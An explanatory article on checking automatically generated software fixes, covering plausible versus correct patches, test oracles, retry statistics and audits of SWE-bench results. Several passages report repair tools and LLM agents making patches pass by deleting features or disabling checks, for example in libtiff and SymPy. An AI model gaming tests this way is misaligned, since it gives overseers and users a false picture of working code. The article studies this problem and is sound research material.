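# Checking AI-Proposed Fixes Before Release: Regression Tests, Integration Checks and Missed Side Effects

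## How automated checking of a proposed fix works

Automated program repair uses software to fix faults in other software. When a program fails, a tool proposes a change to its source code, and automatic checks accept or reject the change. Most repair tools work by trial and error, building the program with each proposed change, running its tests, and trying another change when a test fails. Researchers call this generate-and-validate. In current tools, a large language model usually writes the change. The same method can also repair running systems, where the fix may be a new setting or a restart rather than new code.

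The loop ends when a change passes the checks, but the change can still be wrong if the error is in behaviour they don't cover. This problem is older than language models, and researchers first measured it on much simpler tools.

### Origins and basic terms

Later repair systems followed the approach of GenProg, a system for repairing C programs that Westley Weimer and colleagues presented in 2009. GenProg started with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program failed. It deleted, inserted and swapped statements more or less at random, favoured the variants that passed the most tests, and made new variants from those until one passed every test. Each variant is a *candidate patch*, a proposed change that the system has not yet accepted.

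In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems. They separated *plausible patches*, which pass every check in the loop, from *correct patches*, which remove the fault and keep all intended behaviour. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects, although 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes of functionality rather than bugs. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite they had passed. The other 18 defects had a plausible patch, and two of them had a correct one.

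Of 110 plausible patches from GenProg, 104 were equivalent to deleting a line or block of code, or to making the program return or exit early. Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the defects and correct ones for three, at least as many as GenProg in both cases.

Some of the test scripts that let 37 failures through checked only the program's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. They treated zero as success, whatever the program had printed. These scripts ran the right inputs but had almost no *oracle*, a way to judge whether an observed result is right. An oracle can be an assertion in a test, an older version of the program used as a reference, a general rule such as "no illegal memory access", or a person. *Validation coverage*, the share of relevant behaviour that the checks both exercise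 and judge, therefore depends on oracles as much as on inputs. A line of code that runs in every test has no validation coverage if no oracle judges its results.

A patch *overfits* when it passes the checks used to select it but doesn't meet the wider requirement. A *false acceptance* occurs when the checks pass an incorrect patch, and a *false rejection* occurs when they fail a correct one.

Language models later took over writing the candidates, which made the search far less random. At first, programmers mostly set the order of steps in advance and had the model fill in each one. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, call these designs pipelines and contrast them with agents, in which the model chooses its next action based on what it has just observed. An agent can read files, edit them, run the tests and edit again, so it does much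 of the checking itself. The survey counts 35 papers on pipelines and agents combined in 2024 and 122 in 2025. A later revision reports that systems built on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 resolve 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding set of repair and maintenance jobs. Benchmarks of this family count a task as resolved when the patch passes the supplied tests, so the figure is the share of tasks with a plausible patch.

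Jiang and colleagues also point out a difference from GenProg, which needed a failing test before it could start. An ordinary bug report from a user doesn't include one, so someone, often the agent, has to write it.

### One pass through the loop

*Debugharness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a system for fixing memory faults in C and C++ programs, which serves as the example here. The system's agent receives the source code, the project's tests, and a *proof-of-concept input*, which triggers a known vulnerability, often by crashing the program. The agent also receives the output of a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it makes an illegal memory access and prints where the access happened.

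This **fault report** shows where the symptom appears, but the cause may lie in another file. For example, a vulnerability in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language, caused a crash in the code that calls methods. The mistake was in the code that removes methods, which failed to clear a cache, so a later call picked up a method that no longer existed. The faulty function does not appear in the crash trace. According to Sun and colleagues, agents that only read the trace and the source get stuck at the crash site and propose superficial patches there. Their agent can run the program in a debugger and step backwards from the crash to the origin of the bad value.

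The model then writes a **candidate patch** as a list of lines to remove and add. Models often get the line numbers wrong, and standard tools reject a patch whose surrounding lines do not match the file. DebugHarness therefore searches the source file for the best-matching place and applies the patch there.

The checks come next, usually cheapest first.

| Check | What a pass shows | What stays open |
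|---|---|---|
| Build | The changed code compiles and links | Everything the program does when it runs |
| Reproduction test | The reported failure no longer occurs on the input that revealed it | Other inputs that reach the same fault, and often the correctness of the new result |
| Regression tests | Behaviour that the existing tests examine still works | Behaviour for which nobody wrote a test |
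| Integration checks | The changed component still works with the components it depends on or serves, in the cases tried | Partners, versions and settings absent from the test environment |
| Staged release | Real use causes no rise in the errors or delays that operators measure | Rare requests, slow damage, and anything without a measurement |

A *reproduction test* fails on the faulty version and should pass once the fix is in. For a vulnerability, the test usually reruns the proof-of-concept input. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, run each such input ten times because some faults, such as two threads colliding, appear only intermittently. Their scripts report a failure only if the crash belonging to the vulnerability occurs, so a program that exits with an error message passes. This rule is sensible because refusing a malicious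 file is often the right response, but it means the test cannot distinguish a program that handles an input properly from one that has started to refuse it.

*Regression tests* check that whatever worked before the fix still works after it. In most projects, they are the tests the developers have accumulated over the years. A bug that reached users is some evidence that those tests did not cover the faulty code well, and the patch changes that code.

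DebugHarness marks a patch as verified if the program compiles, survives the proof-of-concept input and passes the test suite. It runs no further checks. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, it marked patches as verified for 179 of 200 vulnerabilities. Sun and colleagues describe this as a success rate in generating plausible patches, although "verified" and "resolved" can easily suggest more. Le and colleagues add one more test to their evaluation, but neither group tests the repaired program with the software it interacts with or with its users.

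In commercial use, a fix usually goes through further checks. An *integration check* might send an order through a shop's payment service after a repair to the code that calculates tax. A staged release sends part of the traffic to the new version first, while operators watch error rates or *environment predicates*, which are true-or-false conditions on the running system such as "every replica is healthy".

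When a check fails, DebugHarness collects the compiler errors, the sanitizer report or the failing tests, has the model summarize them, and gives it the summary as **feedback** for its next attempt. In the experiments, the agent had up to 75 iterations and a budget of one dollar per vulnerability. It produced a passing patch within 30 iterations for more than 70% of the vulnerabilities, and its chance of success fell sharply after 40.

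This feedback is a large part of why the method works, but it covers only what the checks test. Damage outside the checks produces no message and no new attempt, so retries steer the patch towards passing the checks but not towards meeting requirements they omit. This can affect later repairs too, because developers increasingly train models on attempts that passed. In the revised survey by Jiang and colleagues, 24 of 39 representative models released between February 2025 and May 2026 used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes. Le and colleagues warn that each false acceptance in such training data teaches the model to write more patches of the same superficial kind.

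### A worked example: the PHP range() bug

The range() function in the programming language PHP builds a list of evenly spaced values. For example, range(1, 3) returns 1, 2 and 3, and range('a', 'c') returns 'a', 'b' and 'c'. *Define proper semantics for range() function* (Banyard, 2023) proposed clearer rules for the function, which the PHP project adopted for version 8.3. Either end of the range may be an integer, a floating-point number (one with a decimal part) or a string. Other types, such as arrays, cause a type error.

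PHP's *range* function also accepts a number at one end and a string at the other. According to its manual page, if either end is a floating-point number, the result is a list of floating-point numbers. So range(9.9, '0') should treat the string '0' as zero and count down in steps of one from 9.9 to 0.9, giving ten values. In early releases of PHP 8.3, this call crashed the interpreter instead. The developers fixed the bug, GH-13094, in version 8.3.3.

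The cause was a shortcut in how PHP's range() function checked whether both ends of the range were text. PHP labels every value internally with a number for its type: 4 for an integer, 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. Inside range(), a string that holds a digit gets the label 7 instead, to show that it can stand for a character or a number. The code added the labels of the two ends and compared the sum with 12, twice the label for a string. If the sum was below 12, the code used the branch for numbers.

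- For 'a' and 'c' the sum is 6 + 6 = 12, and the code correctly builds a list of letters.
- For 9 and '0' the sum is 4 + 7 = 11, and the code correctly builds a list of numbers.
- For 9.9 and '0' the sum is 5 + 7 = 12. The code takes both for text, treats the contents of 9.9 as the address of a string, and crashes.

Le and colleagues include the bug in their benchmark of security repairs and compare two patches for it. The PHP developers replaced the sum with a direct check for a mixed pair, so that 9.9 and '0' go to the branch for numbers. A more defensive patch keeps the faulty sum but adds a check just before the dangerous memory access, which throws an error if either value is not a string.

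When run through the loop, both patches stop the crash and pass the regression tests that PHP had at the time, so they are equally plausible. A loop that stops at the first passing patch would keep whichever one the model wrote first. But only one is correct, because the defensive patch gives an error for range(9.9, '0'), which should return ten numbers under PHP's rules.

A *developer's test* is one that a project's own developers add together with their fix. The one for GH-13094 calls range(9.9, '0') and compares the result with the exact expected list. The developers' patch passes this test, and the defensive patch fails it. Le and colleagues run the test only after the agent has finished, so it works as a *held-out test*, one whose content and results stay hidden until the patch is final.

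The crashing call in their account appears to be wrong. They give it as range(9.9, []), with an empty array as the second value, but PHP 8.3 already rejects arrays with a type error. PHP's changelog lists the bug as "range(9.9, '0') causes segmentation fault", meaning a crash from illegal memory access. This correction makes the example stronger, because the defensive patch refuses the same call that the bug report was about. Whoever reported the bug would have received an error message instead of a crash, but still wouldn't have got a list.

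The developers wrote the test for this bug together with the fix, once they had worked out what the function should return, so an automated loop could not have used the test when the bug was new. Benchmarks can take such tests from a project's history, but a loop fixing a new bug has to work without one or find the expected result in another source, and in this case the manual would have been enough.

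People also write checks that are too strict. According to the changelog for PHP 8.2.27, the developers removed "overly restrictive" overflow checks from gmp_pow(), a function that raises large integers to a power.

### Kinds of side effect

A *side effect* of a patch is any change in output, state, security or performance other than the intended repair. Ordinary tests compare outputs, so they have a fair chance against wrong results and broken callers, provided someone thought of the case. Few of them measure time or memory, and fewer still send hundreds of requests at once. The main kinds, each with an example, are these:

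- **Changed output.** The defensive PHP patch throws an error for a call that should return ten numbers.
- **Broken caller.** A search function starts to return nothing at all where it used to return an empty list, and the code that counts the results crashes.
- **New vulnerability.** Some of the plausible patches that Qi and colleagues examined introduced integer and buffer overflows, which attackers can sometimes exploit.
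- **Slower or heavier execution.** A patch for the mruby fault that emptied the method cache before every call would stop the crash and slow down every program.
- **Altered data or configuration.** A repair to an import routine strips leading zeros, and the next import overwrites thousands of postcodes in the database.
- **A fault that appears only under load.** A new lock keeps two threads from colliding, works in every test, and freezes the service when hundreds of requests compete for it.

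## What a passing test suite can prove in theory

Tests can miss any of these side effects, either because no test triggers it or because no assertion checks the result. Dijkstra (1970) wrote more generally in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none.

His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds each, the machine would have needed more than 10,000 years to try them all. A processor that checked a billion products a second could now finish in about seven months, but today's computers multiply 64-bit integers, and the same processor would need around 10^22 years to check all of those pairs. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of its possible multiplications in its working life, but nobody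 could know in advance which ones, so users needed all of them to be right.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes exceptions to the rule in its title. If a function accepts only a few inputs, testers can try them all. They can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that the program treats all members of a class alike, and test one member of each class.

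This method would have suited the PHP bug. The faulty comparison in range() checked only the type labels of the two ends, and valid inputs have four possible labels. Sixteen calls, one for each ordered pair, would have covered every decision the comparison could make, including the one that led to the crash. But only someone who had read the code could have picked those sixteen calls. Dijkstra likewise concluded from his multiplier that showing something is correct requires looking inside it. A patch complicates this because changing the code may also change the classes.

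### Why no checker can judge every patch

Al-Bataineh (2026), in *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair*, argues that overfitting has a deeper cause than weak test suites. A correct patch must give an acceptable result on every input the specification covers, which is a property of the program's behavior, not its text. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can decide such a property for all programs, unless every program has it or none does. Therefore, no checker can always tell correct patches from overfitting ones, whether it uses tests, code analysis or a trained model.

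To prove the theorem, suppose a perfect checker could always determine whether a patched tax calculator was correct. For any other program, A, we could write a patch that runs A, ignores its result, and then calculates the tax correctly. This patch is correct if A eventually finishes and incorrect if A runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can do this, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

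This rules out a single procedure that works for all patches, but a machine-checked proof can still settle the matter for one particular patch. Tools for proving that programs terminate are subject to the same limit. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko explain in *Proving Program Termination* that such a tool must never give a wrong answer but may return "unknown".

Al-Bataineh accepts this and lists cases in which a checker can decide the question, such as programs without loops and programs with a finite set of inputs. (Programs with finite inputs also need a time limit, since a single run may never end.) His own example, a small C program with a loop that a termination prover could not settle, arguably belongs on that list. Its only input is an integer, which usually has about four billion possible values, and a computer can try them all.

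A proof also depends on having the right specification. The essay on Dijkstra's line describes a faulty specification for a function that returns the element before x in a list, or the last element if x comes first. It required x to be first whenever the result equals the last element. In the list a, r, x, r, the function correctly returns r, which is also the last element, but x is third, so the correct code fails the specification.

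Al-Bataineh also calls overfitting an unavoidable consequence of undecidability, which seems too strong. A checker that accepts only patches it can prove correct will never accept an incorrect one, but it will reject many correct ones. The theorem therefore forces a trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections, and most repair loops favour accepting more patches. Much overfitting also occurs simply because nobody had written a test for the case, as with range().

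He also proposes that developers report the share of possible inputs that their checks leave unverified. For Dijkstra's multiplier, either one test or a million would leave more than 99.99999999% unverified, so the measure hardly distinguishes a good test suite from a bad one. It also gives equal weight to an input that nobody ever uses and one that arrives every second.

### How likely an accepted patch is to be correct

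It is more useful to ask how often a patch that passes the checks is correct. That depends on three quantities:

- q, the share of candidate patches that are correct;
- t, the true-acceptance rate, which is the share of correct candidates that pass;
- f, the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of incorrect candidates that pass.

Of all candidates, a share q·t are correct and pass, and a share (1 − q)·f are incorrect and pass. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the same two terms for the answers of language models in general. The probability that an accepted patch is correct is the correct share divided by the total:

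q·t / (q·t + (1 − q)·f)

Suppose the checks pass 95% of correct patches and 20% of incorrect ones, and 30% of the model's patches for an easy fault are correct. Out of 1,000 patches, 300 are correct, and 285 of these pass. Of the 700 incorrect patches, 140 pass. So 285 of the 425 patches that pass are correct, or 67%.

For a hard fault, perhaps only 1% of candidates are correct. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 9.5 of the 10 correct ones then pass, along with 198 of the 990 incorrect ones, so under 5% of accepted patches are correct. The checks are the same in both cases, so a team that tried them out on easy faults would get a badly misleading idea of what a pass means on hard ones.

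Accepting more of the correct patches would barely help. Even if all of them were accepted (t = 1), fewer than 5% of accepted patches for the hard fault would be correct. For 95% of accepted patches to be correct, the team would have to cut false acceptances to about 2% of incorrect candidates for the easy fault and about one in 2,000 for the hard one.

The false-acceptance rate also depends on the model that writes the patches. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. Iyengar checked the solutions with the tasks' original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to determine which solutions were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the stronger GPT-4o, presumably because GPT-4o's mistakes were subtler.

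This seems to conflict with Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024). On the same tasks, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found that passing solutions are more likely to be wrong when they come from weaker models. Iyengar presents the newer result as a replication of theirs, but the two papers measure different things. Iyengar measured the share of wrong solutions that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing solutions that are wrong. Under the formula, both results can be true. Suppose the weak model gets 10% of its solutions right, the strong one gets 90% right, and all correct solutions pass. With Iyengar's false-acceptance rates, 88% of the weak model's accepted solutions are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

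Both models are far behind current ones, but a team that switches to a better model still can't assume that its old estimate of f applies.

### What retrying changes

A repair loop tries again after a patch is rejected. If the attempts are independent draws, each has the same chances, so retrying increases the number of accepted patches without changing the proportion of them that are correct for a given fault. Iyengar derives an exact formula for this. Any one candidate passes with probability s = q·t + (1 − q)·f, so a loop allowed N attempts releases a patch with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, and that patch is correct with the probability calculated above.

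The table applies this to 1,000 easy faults and 1,000 hard ones, with the same rates as before.

| Attempts allowed | Patches released, easy faults | Correct among them | Patches released, hard faults | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 425 | 285 | 208 | 10 |
| 5 | 937 | 628 | 687 | 31 |
| 10 | 996 | 668 | 902 | 41 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 671 | 990 | 45 |

With twenty attempts, the loop closes 990 of the 1,000 hard faults, but 945 of those fixes are wrong. With one attempt, it would have released 198 wrong fixes and left most of the faults visibly open.

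When a backlog mixes easy and hard faults, retrying lowers the share of released patches that are correct. If half the faults are easy and half hard, 47% of the patches released after one attempt are correct, but only 36% after twenty. The loop deals with most easy faults within a few attempts and spends the remaining attempts on hard ones, where a pass is weak evidence that the patch is correct. On HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong solutions among those that passed grew with the number of attempts. They traced this to a split between tasks that models solve almost at once and tasks that they hardly ever solve.

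The number of failed attempts is therefore evidence about the patch. In the mixed backlog, a patch that passes on the first attempt has a 47% chance of being correct, while one that first passes on the tenth has an 11% chance, because a fault is more likely to be hard to fix if nine patches for it have already failed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern for mathematical problems. When human experts re-marked answers that had passed an automatic check, they found more errors among answers to problems that had taken more attempts. A loop could count the patches it rejects before one passes, and send patches that pass late to a person for review.

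Whether retries are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong release does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty between 0 and 8, and generated 200 solutions per task. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they treated generating attempts as free. In some settings the best limit was zero. The limits are low because, at a penalty of 4, a release has positive expected value only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct, and in the example above even the easy faults reach only 67%. When the penalty was low, the best limit was much higher for some models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why the models differed.

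They also show that retrying can't always make up for a weaker model. If a strong model is right on its first try more often than a weak model's accepted solutions are right, the weak model can't match its accuracy, no matter how many attempts it gets.

These experiments used short programming exercises and independent attempts. A repair agent reads the error messages from its last attempt, so its candidates are not independent, and both q and f can change between attempts. Feedback may raise q by helping the model understand the fault, but it may also raise f by helping the model find a change that satisfies the tests and nothing more. The formula still holds for each attempt, but we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

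False rejections are usually less harmful, since a loop that rejects a correct patch can try again, but they matter more when there is only one attempt. Iyengar studied an agent that solved 32.5% of 492 real software issues on the first try. When a language model screened the patches and passed only those it rated at least 50% likely to be correct, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct patches and nothing replaced them. Stricter checks therefore work better when the agent has more attempts.

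Retrying does not help if the check rejects every correct patch. Stroebl and colleagues mention this possibility but were unsure whether it occurs in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write automatic checks for the work of agents, suggests that it does. Between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from checks that rejected everything for their task, right or wrong. In one batch, around 70 of 222 checks did this. An average t of 0.95 can therefore include tasks on which t is zero. If the check for such a task accepts some wrong patches, every patch that the loop releases for that task is wrong.

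### Adding more checks

More checks might raise the proportion of correct patches even if retries don't. Passing a check multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by t/f, which is 4.75 in the example. Passing five independent checks of this quality would raise the chance that a patch for the hard fault is correct from 1% to 96%, but the checks would also reject almost a quarter of the correct patches.

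Real checks are rarely independent, and a wrong patch that has passed one check will often pass the next. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how this affects a series of checks when a candidate must pass all of them. In Han's example, half the candidates are correct, each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones, and the verdicts on a wrong candidate have a correlation of 0.3. Of the candidates that pass five checks, 95.3% are correct, whereas assuming independence would give 99.8%. With ten checks, the figures are 98.2% and 99.9994%.

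The outlook is worse if some wrong patches pass every check of the kind in use. If 5% of the wrong candidates for the hard fault do so, then by Han's formula no number of further checks can raise the proportion of accepted patches that are correct above 17%. If the checks also reject some correct patches, there can even be a point after which each new check lowers that proportion.

Han tested this theory only on simulated data, but real checks do overlap in the errors they miss. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematical problems, each marked by eight language models, and a third were approved by at least six of the models. In code repair, such a shared blind spot arises when a model misreads a bug report and then writes both the patch and its test from that misreading. Han advises looking for a different kind of evidence, such as a model from another family or an outside tool,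 before adding more of the same kind.

### Running a line and judging its result

Developers often judge a test suite by its code coverage, the percentage of lines or branches that run during the tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, point out that this figure leaves out how well the assertions judge the results. For a given side effect, the chance of catching it is the product of two probabilities:

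chance that a test triggers it × chance that an assertion notices it once triggered

If the tests trigger 90% of side effects and the assertions detect 30% of those, the suite catches 27%. With the exit-code scripts that Qi and colleagues found, the detection rate is zero for any wrong output that leaves the exit code unchanged.

Line coverage can also overstate the chance that a test suite will trigger a side effect. Any test that used PHP's range() to list letters ran its faulty comparison, so the line counted as covered, but the comparison went wrong only for certain pairs of types. A patch that deletes untested code raises the coverage percentage, even though it may remove a feature that someone uses.

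*An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, by Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues, discusses an experiment on small programs written by students. Researchers added tests that covered every branch of a correct version of each program, and these tests rejected between 40% and 50% of the patches that had passed the original suite. Higher coverage therefore caught more wrong patches, but nobody had established whether the remaining patches were correct.

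Zemín and colleagues then went well beyond branch coverage by adding every input within a fixed range to the tests. For an exercise that converts a number into its digits, a repair tool using the original 16 tests produced four patches, all incorrect. With every number from −64 to 63 added, it still produced two incorrect patches, and the range from −512 to 511 gave the same result. These are only a few patches for one exercise, but they show that a wrong fix can pass tests that cover a 30-line program very densely.

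Zemín and colleagues studied coverage under unusually good conditions. They took the expected results from a correct version of each program, so almost any wrong answer that a test triggered would make an assertion fail. A project with a new bug has no such version, so its coverage figure is likely to be less informative. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether a test reproduces the fault and whether existing behaviour still works. They note that one benchmark, TDD-Bench Verified, also reports coverage of the changed lines separately. Developers can estimate how well their assertions detect faults by planting small ones and counting how many make a test fail.

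### How much a clean run still allows

Testing a random sample of requests can put an upper limit on a program's likely failure rate, though it can't prove the program correct. Suppose a patched program fails on a share p of real requests. The chance that n randomly chosen requests all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is just under 5% for p = 0.1% and n = 3,000. After 3,000 clean runs, we can rule out failure rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is close to 3/n.

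For a service with ten million requests a day, a failure limit of 0.1% allows 10,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developers would need 30 million clean runs.

The calculation assumes that each run is an independent random draw from real user requests and that no failure goes unnoticed. If the assertions detect only a third of failures, 3,000 clean runs give a limit of 0.3% on the failure rate.

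Regression suites don't meet the sampling assumption, so a pass can't be converted into a failure rate. Developers choose the tests, usually to cover old bugs and cases they happened to think of, and many tests are close copies of each other. A suite of 3,000 tests may omit a kind of call that users make every minute, and running the suite again adds no information. Choosing tests by hand can also help, because a developer who picks awkward cases may find a fault that random requests wouldn't trigger for months.

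The repair loop causes a further problem because it selects a patch for having passed. If twenty candidates each fail on a different 0.1% of requests, each has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 sampled requests, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The loop would keep that one, and its clean record would be partly luck. To apply the rule of three properly, developers have to draw a fresh sample after choosing the patch. Held-out tests exist for the same reason.

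A staged release comes closest to meeting the rule's conditions because the requests come from real users. If the new version handles 1% of ten million daily requests and all 100,000 succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.003%. The full release could therefore still have up to 300 failures a day, and the sample won't include a job that runs only at the end of the month.

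## Experiments with held-out tests: how often passing patches are wrong

Researchers can measure how often passing patches are wrong by checking each one with held-out evidence after a repair tool has chosen it. This evidence may be a second test suite, a comparison with the developers' own fix, or a careful reading by a person.

A patch that fails a valid held-out test is wrong, but both sets of tests can miss the same error, so these experiments usually give a minimum for the share of passing patches that are wrong. They can also overestimate that share, because a held-out test may itself be mistaken.

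Most of these experiments measure the share of passing patches that are wrong, which depends on the quality of the tool's candidate patches as well as the tests.

### GenProg's patches, run again

Qi and colleagues had to check GenProg's patches in two steps, because many had not passed the first set of tests. When they reran the GenProg team's 414 published patches and compared the outputs properly, 304 gave a wrong result on at least one input in the test suite used to accept them.

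The fault was in the harness, the program that runs the tests and records the results, and in the test scripts it called. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only the exit code, and 137 of 155 patches got through for that reason. PHP's test script is itself a PHP program, and the harness ran it on the interpreter that GenProg had just patched, so a broken patch could corrupt its own test results. The harness also read only the upper eight bits of the status code, which are zero when a program dies from an illegal memory access, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could count as a pass. Only 29 of the 196 published PHP patches actually passed.

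Qi and colleagues compared each of the remaining 110 plausible patches with the developers' fix and wrote a new test for every patch they judged wrong. Only five of these patches, which really did pass the original tests, were correct, so 95% were wrong. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, and GenProg made the test pass by removing the feature. One such patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, a test showed an overflow check firing when it shouldn't, but no test covered a case where it should fire. The patches deleted the check, which reopened a vulnerability that could let attackers run their own code.

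Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added their new tests and repeated every run that had produced a wrong patch. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none. This is partly because GenProg could rarely have produced a correct patch. A later tool's candidates included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have made only three of those patches.

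### Two full test suites for the same program

Large old programs often have thin test suites, so GenProg's record might have reflected only the quality of the tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment with homework from a beginners' programming course. The six assignments had model solutions of only 13 to 24 lines, and each had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements. The researchers built the other mostly with KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to reach every branch of a program, and took the expected results from the instructor's solution.

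GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, tried to repair 778 faulty submissions using the instructor's tests, and the KLEE tests served as the held-out set. For both tools, the median passing patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. When a submission passed most of its tests before the repair, as working software usually does when somebody reports a bug, the tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

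One assignment, a function that returns the median of three numbers, shows how this happens. A student's version failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg worked from the six KLEE tests, and one of its patches effectively added a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Among the six tests, the second number is smaller than the first only in (2, 0, 1), where the third number is the correct answer, so the patched program passes all six. The instructor's tests include (6, 2, 8) and (8, 6, 2), where the rule returns 8 and 2 instead of 6. The student's program had failed one of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched program fails two.

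The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves, and they kept resubmitting until the deadline. Their final versions also failed many held-out tests, and Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these versions and the tools' patches. The students were beginners, so the result can't be assumed to hold for professionals.

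Larger samples of the tests led to better patches. The choice of suite also mattered. Patches that GenProg built from the instructor's tests did far better on the KLEE tests than patches built from the KLEE tests did on the instructor's. Trimming each patch to its smallest working form made no measurable difference. Letting several patches for the same bug vote on the output helped only slightly, and only where the individual patches were poor.

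### More candidates, fewer correct repairs

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) continued each search past the first passing patch, for up to 12 hours per defect, to count how many others passed. They used two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, on the 69 real defects in GenProg's benchmark. Both tools try the same kinds of edit, such as adding a condition or swapping one variable for another. SPR orders the candidates by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model of patches that people had written.

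For 45 of the 69 defects, no candidate was correct under any setting. Of the other 24, 15 had at most one correct candidate, and none had more than four. With Prophet's standard settings, the search found 2,564 passing patches for programs other than PHP, of which seven were correct, and 285 for PHP, of which 18 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which had more than 8,000 tests, while no other program in the benchmark had more than 773.

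They then enlarged the search by letting the tools edit more places in the program and write more complicated conditions. The larger search included correct patches for five more defects, but Prophet found fewer correct repairs. The table covers only defects that had a correct patch among the candidates.

| Outcome with Prophet | Standard search | Largest search |
|---|---|---|
| Defects with a correct candidate | 19 | 24 |
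| First passing patch is correct | 15 | 6 |
| First passing patch is wrong | 4 | 11 |
| No passing patch within 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

In 11 cases a wrong patch passed before the tool reached the correct one, and in seven the tool was still testing candidates when time ran out. SPR's correct repairs fell from 11 to seven.

Prophet succeeded in 15 of 19 cases even though so few of the passing patches were correct. The tests could not distinguish the correct patches from the other passing ones, so this success came from Prophet's ranking, which used knowledge from outside the test suite. A language model has much more of this knowledge because it has learned from vast amounts of human code, and it tends to write a sensible edit first. The ratios of hundreds to one come from tools that list edits mechanically, so we should not expect them from a current agent.

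### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Most evidence about language-model agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a real issue, which is a bug report or request from a project's users, and the code from before the developers resolved it. The agent returns a patch without seeing the benchmark's tests, though it may have used tests it wrote itself to choose that patch.

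The benchmark then runs the agent's version against the test files that the developers changed alongside their own fix. Tests on the FAIL_TO_PASS list failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they serve as reproduction tests. Tests on the PASS_TO_PASS list passed both times and serve as regression tests. A parser extracts each test's result from the printed log, and the task counts as resolved if every test on both lists passes.

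In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks, and it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. The review was narrower than the name suggests. *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that the reviewers checked whether the tests would reject a valid patch, but did not measure whether they would accept a wrong one. Later auditors studied this second problem by taking patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and checking them against evidence the benchmark had not used.

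### An audit of 877 passing patches

In *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined all 877 passing patches from three leading agents on SWE-bench Verified.

The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed, so a patch can break something that another file tests and still count as resolved. Wang and colleagues therefore first ran each project's full test suite. They reran tests with differing results 20 times to weed out unreliable ones, and ignored failures over details such as trailing spaces. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. One of these, for the web framework Django, changed how it encodes session data in an older format, so the existing decoding function could no longer read that data. The tests that caught these patches were already in the projects, so a repair loop could catch such cases by running the full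 suite, though that takes time on a large project.

The second check was *differential testing*, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and examines every difference in behaviour. Here the two versions were the agent's patch and the developers' fix. A tool called PatchDiff finds the functions each patch affects, then gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code and prompts it to write tests that pass on one version and fail on the other. It found a repeatable difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%. The full test suites had missed 215 of these.

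One such patch was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Users had reported that when automatic evaluation was switched off, creating a point sometimes failed with an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the coordinates were real. The developers repaired the check for imaginary numbers. The agent passed the tests by disabling the check whenever evaluation was off, much as GenProg had disabled a check ten years earlier. This removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test created such a point, and only the developers' version rejected it.

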